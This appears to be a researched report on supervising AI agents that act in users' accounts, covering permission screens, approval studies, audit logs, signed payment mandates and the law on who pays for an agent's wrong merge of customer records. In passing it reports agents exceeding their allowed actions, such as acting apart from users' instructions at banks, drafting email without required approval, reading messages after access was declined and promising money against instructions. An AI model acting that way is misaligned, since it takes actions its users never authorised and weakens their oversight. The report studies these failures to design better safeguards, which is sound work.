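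Operators could collect better figures, but they often can't tell which changes came from agents. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that major US banks are detecting unauthorized outside agents in customers' accounts. Some of the agents attempted actions that appeared independent of the user's instructions. A bank can do little to confirm this, because the instructions are in the customer's conversation with another company's product.

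The agent provider has the instructions and can count the tasks. If operators also told it which changes users later reversed, the provider and operators could calculate how many of every 10,000 merges users had to undo. That figure would still leave out mistaken merges that nobody noticed, so they would need to check a random sample of the remaining merges by hand.

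## Whether users' approval keeps agents in bounds

Checking merges by hand afterwards finds mistakes only once they are in the records. Dana could catch some of them earlier if the assistant had to ask her first. Agents ask for agreement at two points. When Dana connects the assistant, she consents once to a set of permissions, which may last for months and cover actions that nobody has thought of yet. Later, the assistant may ask her to approve a particular action, such as merging records 1041 and 1187. Her approval is useful only if she reads the request.

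### What a permission screen leaves out

When Dana reads "View and edit your contacts" on a consent page, she learns that the assistant can change contacts. The page doesn't show that "your contacts" means 12,000 records, whether she can reverse a merge, or when the assistant will ask for her approval again.

The settings behind such a page can also mislead. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an email draft without asking, and users could only rule this out by cutting off the tool altogether. ChatGPT asked before every such action in its ordinary chat mode. In agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, it had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.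 Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder, and an old session kept that access when reopened.

Even a user who had read every label carefully would have been wrong about what the agents could do, though a draft email does little harm and these products change quickly. Michael and Roesner also cite a survey of 18 web agents, which found missing or deceptive options for withdrawing permission and access broader than users had selected.

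Users also make mistakes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the US which data an imaginary assistant could share with other services. Some requests included data the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants to watch for this. Nobody gave the right permissions throughout, and only 18.7% did so for at least nine in ten types of data. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they recognized that it wasn't. The decisions were hypothetical and concerned sharing data, so people might be more careful about letting an agent change their records.

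*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that people understand agents mainly through what they can see. How closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent, but also on how much time they have and how tired they are.

### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Full Disk Access is a Mac setting that lets a program bypass most of the system's privacy controls. Apple says it exists so that backup programs can work. A single switch gives the program access to the user's files, mail, messages and browsing history, so someone who wants an agent to tidy one folder may end up giving it access to all of these.

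At the start of October 2026, Apple warned that AI agents were making the macOS permission Full Disk Access more dangerous (Bell, *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, 2026). In a statement reproduced in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026), Apple said some developers use the permission in ways that expose people's data "without users' full knowledge and understanding", including the messages of people they write to. Apple promised new controls that would let users grant this access only through "very explicit user action", but did not describe them.

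Heer connects the announcement to a complaint by Jason Aten, who wrote in *Inc* that Meta's agent Muse had read and uploaded his messages after he declined to connect them. Meta replied that Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a separate messages connector. Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the events, concluded that Aten must have turned on Full Disk Access at some point. Heer finds Aten's account confusing. A technology writer and his readers couldn't agree on what he had allowed, which is a bad sign for the permission.

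A sterner warning would help people who don't realise how much access they are granting. It would do less for those who grant broad access to avoid prompts, like Heer, who gives Full Disk Access to disk utilities and a design program so they won't ask for permission as he moves around his drives. Limiting an agent's access to certain folders and a few hours would be more useful than another dialog box. Heer also expects Apple to exempt its own assistant, Siri, which would give Apple an advantage over the agents it warns users about.

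### A hundred prompts or one list

If Dana's assistant finds 50 pairs of duplicates and asks before each merge and each email, she has to answer 100 prompts. In one experiment, people took an average of 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). At that speed, Dana would need about 13 minutes.

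Eight seconds isn't long enough to find out whether J. Ortega and Juan Ortega are the same man. If she spent a minute on each merge and eight seconds on each email, the job would take nearly an hour, and she might as well merge the records herself. Mistakes would also be rare, which makes it hard to keep reading closely. If the assistant gets 99.5% of merges right, fewer than one in four jobs of this size will contain a bad merge.

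The assistant could instead show Dana one list of 50 rows, each with the two records, the details that would be kept, and the email that would follow. She would still have to read the list, but she could put the doubtful pairs at the top, untick the Ortegas and approve the rest with one click. If the assistant asked about each pair separately, the Ortegas might come up thirty-first, looking just like the thirty pairs before them. Dana's approval should cover only the rows she saw, and SUDP can enforce that limit.

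However, one click can approve a list of 50 rows that nobody has read. Yan didn't test lists. A useful experiment would plant the same few wrong merges in a list and in a series of prompts, then count how many of those merges people caught in each format.

A high approval rate in a product wouldn't show whether users' approval keeps agents in bounds either. If nearly all of an agent's requests are sensible, users are right to approve nearly all of them. A more informative measure would be how often users approve requests they should have refused.

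### What people approve when an agent asks

In a related study by Yan in August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

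One group had to approve every action. For another group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The last group wrote rules in advance.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including any set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
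| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Asking participants about every action stopped the most unrequested actions, yet four in ten still went ahead. It would be hard to lower that share with a better detector, because the model already referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them.

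Some of those approvals weren't mistakes, since users are entitled to extend a task. In the first group, 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome even though they hadn't asked for it. The money and accounts also weren't real. But 35% of the same group let the assistant permanently delete the timesheet, and 35% let it read private messages, though the day's tasks required neither.

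The whole session took about 11 minutes, too short to measure how much worse people get with repetition. Michael and Roesner expect frequent prompts to wear users down, based on earlier research into privacy fatigue. People would probably also take less care in real use because seven of Yan's 18 prompts concerned something the user hadn't requested, and Dana would see far fewer of those.

### Rules written in advance

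The participants who wrote rules had a promising method. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four consequences instead of judging technical tool names. The consequences were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule applied across every service the assistant used.

The 35 participants in this group put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved most of what the assistant proposed when it prompted them. Of the 148 unrequested actions they let through, 133 followed a person's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action involving private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked all of these without disrupting the tasks, but only 10 participants chose it. Participants could not have known this beforehand, and "ask" must have looked like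 the careful choice.

It isn't clear why this group approved so much. Part of the gap arises because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt to refuse, but that can't explain why the group stopped fewer unrequested actions overall. Yan recruited extra people for this group after random assignment ended, but the original sample gave a similar result. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap with the group that approved everything remained reliable, but the gap with the model-reviewed group did not. Participants who wrote rules felt as much in control as everyone else.

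Rules of this kind also depend on software that recognises the consequences of using a tool. Yan built a classifier that reads each tool's name, description and inputs. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

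Dana's merge tool edits one record and removes another, so it is unclear whether "never delete" would cover it. The classifier also evaluates each tool as a whole, so an email to Ruth Adler and an email to a thief would fall under the same rule. A fixed check on each call's recipient can distinguish the two.

### Predicting the user's answer

Software could also learn from a user's earlier choices and answer some approval prompts for them. Wu and colleagues built a model that combines a person's past decisions with those of similar people, and it predicted participants' choices correctly 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no history for a person, and decisions from one to four earlier requests added 10.8 percentage points. When it answered only with high confidence, its accuracy was 94.4%, but it left many decisions unmade.

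If these rates carried over to Dana's 100 prompts, the model would answer about 15 of them differently than she would have. The more cautious version would get about six wrong in every 100 it answered. But the rates come from decisions about sharing data, so they may not hold for merges.

A deeper problem is that the measure counts a model's choice as correct if the user would have chosen the same, and these users shared too much. A perfect prediction of Dana's choices would include the merges she would have approved in a hurry. Her history may show that she doesn't mind the assistant emailing customers, but it doesn't show whether the Ortegas are one man or two.

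Janus, a test system from the University of Washington and its collaborators, combines prediction with rules. Zhou and Zhang explain that it applies the user's standing rules first and passes any call those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. The paper *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six such assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every situation.

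One part of Janus turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan points out that a rule that suits one case may not suit the next. Suppose Dana approves a merge of two records that differ only in the phone number, and the assistant proposes merging all such pairs. That would save her dozens of prompts, but it could also merge the records of a father and son who share a name and an address. Tests with simulated users can show that such rules go wrong, but not how often a real sales manager would notice the problem before agreeing to one.

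### Previews and time to undo

A preview shows what will change before it happens. Before a merge, Dana could see both records beside the final version, including the phone number that would be lost. The operator's software should generate this preview from the pending change, because the assistant's summary may leave out an important detail.

Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible changes. The action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, and the user can still undo it afterwards. Dana would not have to click to approve each correct merge. Yan did not test the idea, so there is no figure for how many mistakes users would catch.

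How long users should be able to undo a change depends on how people discover the mistake. A ten-second countdown helps if Dana spots an obvious slip while she is watching. But she may not learn that the Ortegas' records were merged until the son receives his father's invoice a month later, so the software would need to keep the original records for at least that month. By then, colleagues may have added new orders to the merged record, and someone would have to work out which man placed each one.

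Zhou and Zhang note that some services can cancel a pending request or report whether it went through, while others offer only part of this. A refund can make up for a wrong payment, but a wrong email is best caught before it is sent. The software could hold Dana's 50 messages until the next morning, which would also give her time to correct a merge before the customer hears about it.

### Which changes a person should still confirm

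Since people approve so much of what an agent proposes, the software should ask for approval only when stronger measures can't settle whether to allow an action. If an action is never part of the task, the software should refuse it without asking. For example, it should block an export of the customer list rather than ask Dana, who might approve it. But the assistant can correct the format of a postcode without asking, provided the software keeps the old version and records the change.

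The case for asking users to confirm an action is strongest when the action is hard to reverse and its correctness depends on something the user knows and the software doesn't. This includes messages to people outside the company, payments and promises of money, publication, and permanent deletion. It also includes any request to widen the agent's own permissions, since one approval can authorise many later actions. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can find out afterwards what happened.

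Merges fall between these groups. If the software keeps the originals, Dana can check most of her 50 pairs quickly, but she should decide on any pair with different first names or dates of birth. If it erases the originals, she should confirm every pair. Once she has decided on the merges, she needs to approve the emails, which she can do by checking one template and a list of recipients instead of 50 separate messages. If a duplicate belongs to a colleague, the request should go to that colleague, because Dana's approval doesn't cover someone else's customer.

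This arrangement follows from the studies, but none of them tested it, and Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts may not make people more careful. The group whose prompts a model had screened saw 10 instead of 18 but was no better at refusing. Dana's employer could test its own staff by adding a few plainly wrong pairs to each list and counting how many people untick them. The software would never merge these pairs, even if someone left them ticked.

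## Who answers for what an agent did

Suppose the assistant merges the two Ortegas' records without asking, and they turn out to be father and son. It then emails the father a notice that lists the son's private phone number and recent orders. The merged record keeps only the father's card, so a month later the company charges him $900 for something his son bought. Both men complain. Dana's employer has to find out what happened before anyone can decide who should bear the cost.

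### What a record of the merge must hold

To reconstruct this one change, the employer would need the following.

| What to record | Entry for the Ortega merge | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana, signed in through her employer | Operator |
| Agent and version | assistant-7, with the versions of its model and standing instructions | Agent provider |
| Grant | A token for editing contacts, valid from 9:02 to 10:02, and the consent behind it | Operator |
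| Instruction | "Merge my duplicates and email the customers affected" | Agent provider |
| Content the agent read | Both records as they stood at 9:14, including any notes | Agent provider, and the operator if it keeps old versions |
| Action | The call to merge the records, with its exact inputs and time | Both |
| Result | The merged record, the details it dropped, and the email as sent | Operator and the email company |

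No single company has all of this. If the assistant attaches the same run number to every call, the operator and the provider can match their entries. Otherwise, someone has to match them by time, which is error-prone when the assistant makes 50 merges in two minutes.

NIST's planned project would examine logs that trace an action to the agent's own identity and then to the person who delegated the permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. With such a log, the employer would know whose assistant made the merge, but not why the assistant mistook two men for the same person.

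Responsibility depends on what the assistant read, which is the hardest evidence to use. The provider can keep all the text the model received before it chose to merge the Ortegas' records, but the text alone doesn't show which part led to that choice. Investigators could repeat the step many times, with and without a suspicious note. If the model merged the records in 90 of 100 runs with the note and in 5 of 100 without it, the note probably caused the merge. This test requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired. Keeping the text also creates another copy of customers' personal details, so the employer and the provider should agree on how long to store it.

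The record of the grant needs to contain more than a token. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) want it to include the purpose, the limits, the period and the conditions for revoking it. They work for ChainIT, which sells such systems, but they usefully distinguish proof that someone once granted authority from proof that the authority still held at the moment of the action. If Dana's employer reassigned the Ortegas' accounts to a colleague at 9:10, her consent at 9:02 was genuine, but the merge at 9:14 was outside her authority.

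### When the log names only Dana

If the assistant worked through Dana's browser, the operator's log may contain only her name, the two record numbers and a time. Dana could offer her chat history with the assistant as evidence that she never chose this merge, but her employer couldn't check it independently.

The employer also has to find the assistant's other mistakes. Dana has merged records by hand for years, and nothing in the log distinguishes her merges from the assistant's. Her colleagues must either check every merge or guess which ones the assistant made from how quickly they were done.

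The operator's support staff cannot tell from the log whether the merge function has a bug, a thief has Dana's password, or Dana is using an AI agent. They should fix a bug, lock the account if the password was stolen, and perhaps do nothing if Dana is using an agent. The "act" field of a delegated token, if logged, would at least have shown that Dana did not act personally.

### Signed records of what a user authorized

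Companies that handle payments have a strong interest in proving what a customer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides a way to do this when an AI agent does the shopping. More than 60 firms backed it at launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and pay. Suppose Dana asks a shopping agent for an office chair. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

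1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed description of the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash of the shop's description, which ties them to this basket.
3. A "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no language model, shows Dana the purchase. She approves it and signs.
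4. The company that holds her payment details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket it described, and completes the sale. Signed receipts record the outcome.

Dana can also let the agent buy while she is away. She then signs a set of limits, such as one office chair for at most $200, instead of a basket. These limits include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the shop and the payment companies check it against her limits.

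If someone later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what each party saw, which a log that records only the name "Dana" can't do. A shop that charged $400 for a basket Dana signed at $180 couldn't produce a matching hash. If the agent bought two chairs and the shop accepted the order, the shop failed to make a check that the protocol requires.

A signature is much weaker evidence of what Dana wanted. The agent drafts the mandates after interpreting the user's request, and the specification doesn't cover how it does so. Suppose Dana mentions her bad back, and the agent drafts a mandate for "one office chair, at most $200". She signs it, and the agent buys a backless stool for $150 that the shop lists as an office chair. Every signature is valid and the purchase is within every limit. If Dana complains, whoever settles the dispute would need the conversation that came before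 her signature.

AP2's introduction raises the question of how a merchant can be sure a request reflects the user's true intent, without errors or "hallucinations". Signed mandates help with this only when the user reads what she signs, but participants in Yan's experiment approved many actions they had never asked for.

The specification also lets shops and payment companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of checking the user's own credential. The evidence of what Dana approved may then come from the company whose agent she is complaining about. AP2 leaves disputes to others, so even a complete set of mandates doesn't determine who pays. AP2 covers only purchases, so a similar record of merges would require the operator to take the shop's role and sign a description of each pending merge.

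### Why the law treats the assistant as a tool

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under that person's control. The agent must take reasonable care and put the principal's interests first. The principal must honour what the agent does within the agent's authority, including steps that nobody spelled out. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the postal service would have cost $75. The assistant probably had the authority to do this, because a reasonable person could have believed the boss would accept it.

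Dana's assistant isn't an agent in this sense, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US common law that courts often follow, requires an agent to be a person, and under section 1.04 a computer program is not one. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that the law treats a program as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Courts have reached a similar result under anti-hacking law, where a person does the accessing. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the hard part is working out which person.

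This removes an excuse that Dana would have had with a human helper. An employer usually doesn't answer for harm an employee causes while off on private business, known as a "frolic". DeMott rejects the comparison between a frolic and a software malfunction, even one that neither the software's designer nor its user could have anticipated.

Using software instead of a human assistant also removes someone Dana could sue. A human assistant who carelessly merged the Ortegas would have broken a duty of care to her. The software has no such duty and no money, so Dana or her employer must seek compensation from the company that made it. Calling the product an "agent" doesn't settle whether that company owes them the loyalty and care of a human agent. Desai and Riedl suggest using agency law as a list of harms that designers should prevent, rather than applying it directly to software. They also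 point out that computer science has so far paid little attention to conflicts of interest.

### Contracts that an agent makes

The law is clearest when the agent buys something. Every US state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, programs can form a contract for the people who use them even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. Dana therefore can't cancel her chair order merely because she never saw it. The drafters expected programs to stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw that AI might go beyond them and left courts room to adapt.

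Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes, but mostly not those made by an agent. It protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program. If Dana types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's automated order page, and the page gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel the order. She must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from the goods. If her own assistant orders 100, this protection doesn't apply, because Dana didn't make the error herself.

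She might also be able to avoid the order if she and the shop had agreed on a procedure for catching mistakes, such as a confirmation message for any order above 50. She can do so if she followed the procedure, the shop didn't, and the message would have caught the mistake. Otherwise, she depends on the general law of mistake and her contract with the shop.

The United Nations' trade-law commission has published a newer set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The rules bind nobody until a country enacts them. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. A surprising result alone does not change this attribution. To identify the user, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

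Article 8, which is optional, would soften this. The other party couldn't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The investor whose agent bought 72 eggs would still have to pay, because a grocer has no reason to find that order odd. But if an agent ordered 10,000 boxes of paper for an office of eight that usually buys ten, the supplier ought to suspect an error. According to the guide, the article also covers interference by third parties, which would seem to include prompt injection.

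Private instructions to an agent are a poor defence against someone who didn't know about them. DeMott describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's company had authorized its representative to hire singers only on unusual terms that tied their pay to revenue. He offered them ordinary terms, and the company was liable because the singers had no reason to suspect the restriction. The businessman who dealt with Heyneman's AI agent might make a similar argument, because the agent promised 24,000 Swiss francs against Heyneman's instructions. The comparison isn't exact, because Edison's representative was human.

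Suppose Dana's assistant promises an angry customer a refund from her work email. The address alone wouldn't oblige her employer to pay. In another case DeMott discusses, a man with an email address at a company's domain ordered railway cars for scrap and left $115,757.36 unpaid. The court refused to make the company pay. But Dana is a sales manager, and customers can reasonably expect sales managers to offer refunds, so her employer would have a harder time refusing.

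These contract rules don't determine who pays for the Ortega merge, because changing a company's own records isn't a contract with anyone. UNCITRAL's guide adds that linking an action to a person doesn't establish that the person is liable. It also leaves users' claims against the system's supplier to other law.

### Why Air Canada's chatbot is a limited guide

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him false information. The chatbot told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

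The case was fairly easy because only one company was responsible for the chatbot and its use. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website to talk to its own customers, and it could have corrected the answer or removed the tool. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who had the same problem and honoured the wrong prices his AI system quoted, without a lawsuit.

With Dana's assistant, those roles belong to different parties. The agent provider built it, Dana chose it and gave it a vague instruction, her employer left in place the setting that let her connect it, and the operator's software carried out the merge. To the son, her employer looks much like Air Canada, because the email about his orders came from the company he buys from. *Moffatt* therefore supports his argument, though it does not bind other courts. It does not help the employer recover its losses from the provider.

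### New rules on AI and defective products

Air Canada's argument would also fail in California. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the bill has applied since 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition narrow.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A defendant may still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. If the son sued in California, the provider couldn't blame the assistant, but it could blame Dana for making an ambiguous request, and she could respond that the provider's assistant should have asked her what she meant.

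The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for certain damage caused by defects, without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An assistant already on sale by then may stay under the old rules, at least until its maker changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

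Several of the rules seem well suited to AI agents:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- An attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so prompt injection would be no excuse if the product was defective.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so.
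- No contract can exclude or limit this liability to the injured person.

The user still has to prove a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, or qualify for a presumption that one exists. A court must presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that a defect is likely, but the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, so courts will have to decide how much resistance to it people are entitled to expect.

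These rules would help someone whose assistant permanently deleted her family photographs, but they would do almost nothing about the Ortegas. Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, such as Dana's customer records. Under the directive's recitals, a data leak is different from the destruction of data, and neither an invasion of privacy nor a purely financial loss triggers liability by itself. The corruption of the records would also cause no material loss if the employer could restore them from a backup at no cost.

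### How contracts move the loss

Contracts will often matter more than any of these laws. Software companies commonly refuse to pay for indirect losses and cap what they pay for other losses, often at what the customer paid over a recent period. Suppose Dana's assistant costs $20 a month and its terms cap damages at a year's fees. If her employer spends $3,000 checking the assistant's other merges, the most it could recover is $240, even if it proves the provider was careless. If the provider tells users in its terms to review the assistant's work, it would also have a reason to blame Dana.

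If Dana signed up on her own, her employer has no contract with the provider. The cap might then not apply to its claim, but the employer would have to sue for negligence, and courts often refuse compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

Operators have less need for a cap if the contract makes the customer responsible. Business software terms commonly hold the customer responsible for anything that happens under an employee's login. Under SAP's specific rule for agents, a customer that connects one through its own MCP server takes full responsibility for that server.

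Under terms like these, most of the loss stays with the employer, which designed neither product. A large company can negotiate better terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard wording that could make negotiation easier, but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved. Its terms are also meant for contracts between trading partners, so they wouldn't necessarily help an employer against an agent provider.

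Low caps also weaken the incentive to build safer agents. A provider that risks $240 per customer has little financial reason to add a check for fathers and sons. Kolt (2026, *Notre Dame Law Review*) doubts that the usual ways to control human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on AI agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. If that is right, the threat of paying damages has to influence the companies that make and connect the agents.

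### The claims over the Ortegas

The table lists the likely claims. "Untested" means that existing rules could apply, but it is unclear how a court would apply them to an outside agent.

| Claim against | Who would bring it | Main difficulty | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The father, for the $900 | Showing that he didn't place the order | Largely settled |
| Employer | The son, for the disclosure | Outside strong privacy laws, proving a loss that courts compensate | Duties to protect data are settled; their application here is untested |
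| Dana | Her employer, for the clean-up | Showing that she was careless or broke a rule | Discipline is familiar; damages are untested |
| Agent provider | Dana or her employer, for the clean-up | The cap, and proof of a fault | Untested |
| Agent provider | The son, for the disclosure | No contract, and product rules that exclude leaks | Untested |
| Operator | The employer, for the lost data | The software carried out a valid request | Untested, unless the operator broke a specific promise |

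The father has the simplest claim. He never agreed to buy what his son ordered, so the company should return his money and collect it from the son. His claim is the same whether a clerk or an AI agent confused the accounts.

The son's strongest claim would also be against the employer. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work. The son would therefore argue that Dana was careless to let the assistant send those emails unchecked, rather than that the assistant was itself the company's agent. If the employer had banned AI assistants, it could discipline Dana, but the ban would be a weak defense against his claim because handling customer records was her job. In the EU, he could instead rely on the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss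 when a company breaches its duties. In much of the US, he might struggle to show that his father's learning about his orders caused him any loss.

How much Dana is at fault depends mostly on what she knew and what her employer allowed. She would look careless if she had seen the assistant confuse relatives before, or had approved a list with the Ortegas on it. If the company had chosen the assistant and told its staff to use it, most of the fault would not be hers. Her employer is much more likely to discipline her than to sue her, and the record of her instruction could show whether discipline is fair.

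To succeed in a claim against the provider, the employer would probably have to show not just that the assistant made a mistake, but that the provider should have done something differently, such as making the assistant ask before it merged the records of people with different first names. Internal tests in which the assistant often confused relatives would be strong evidence. The provider holds those tests and the transcript of Dana's run, so the employer would need a court order or a contract that gives it access.

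The operator has the strongest defence, because it received a valid request from an account with permission to make it. Its defence would be weaker if it had promised to keep merged records for 30 days but erased them at once, or if its merge tool had combined the records despite a warning that the dates of birth differed. A promise about backups is enforceable no matter who started the merge, and it may be worth more to Dana's employer than a lawsuit over the assistant's judgment.
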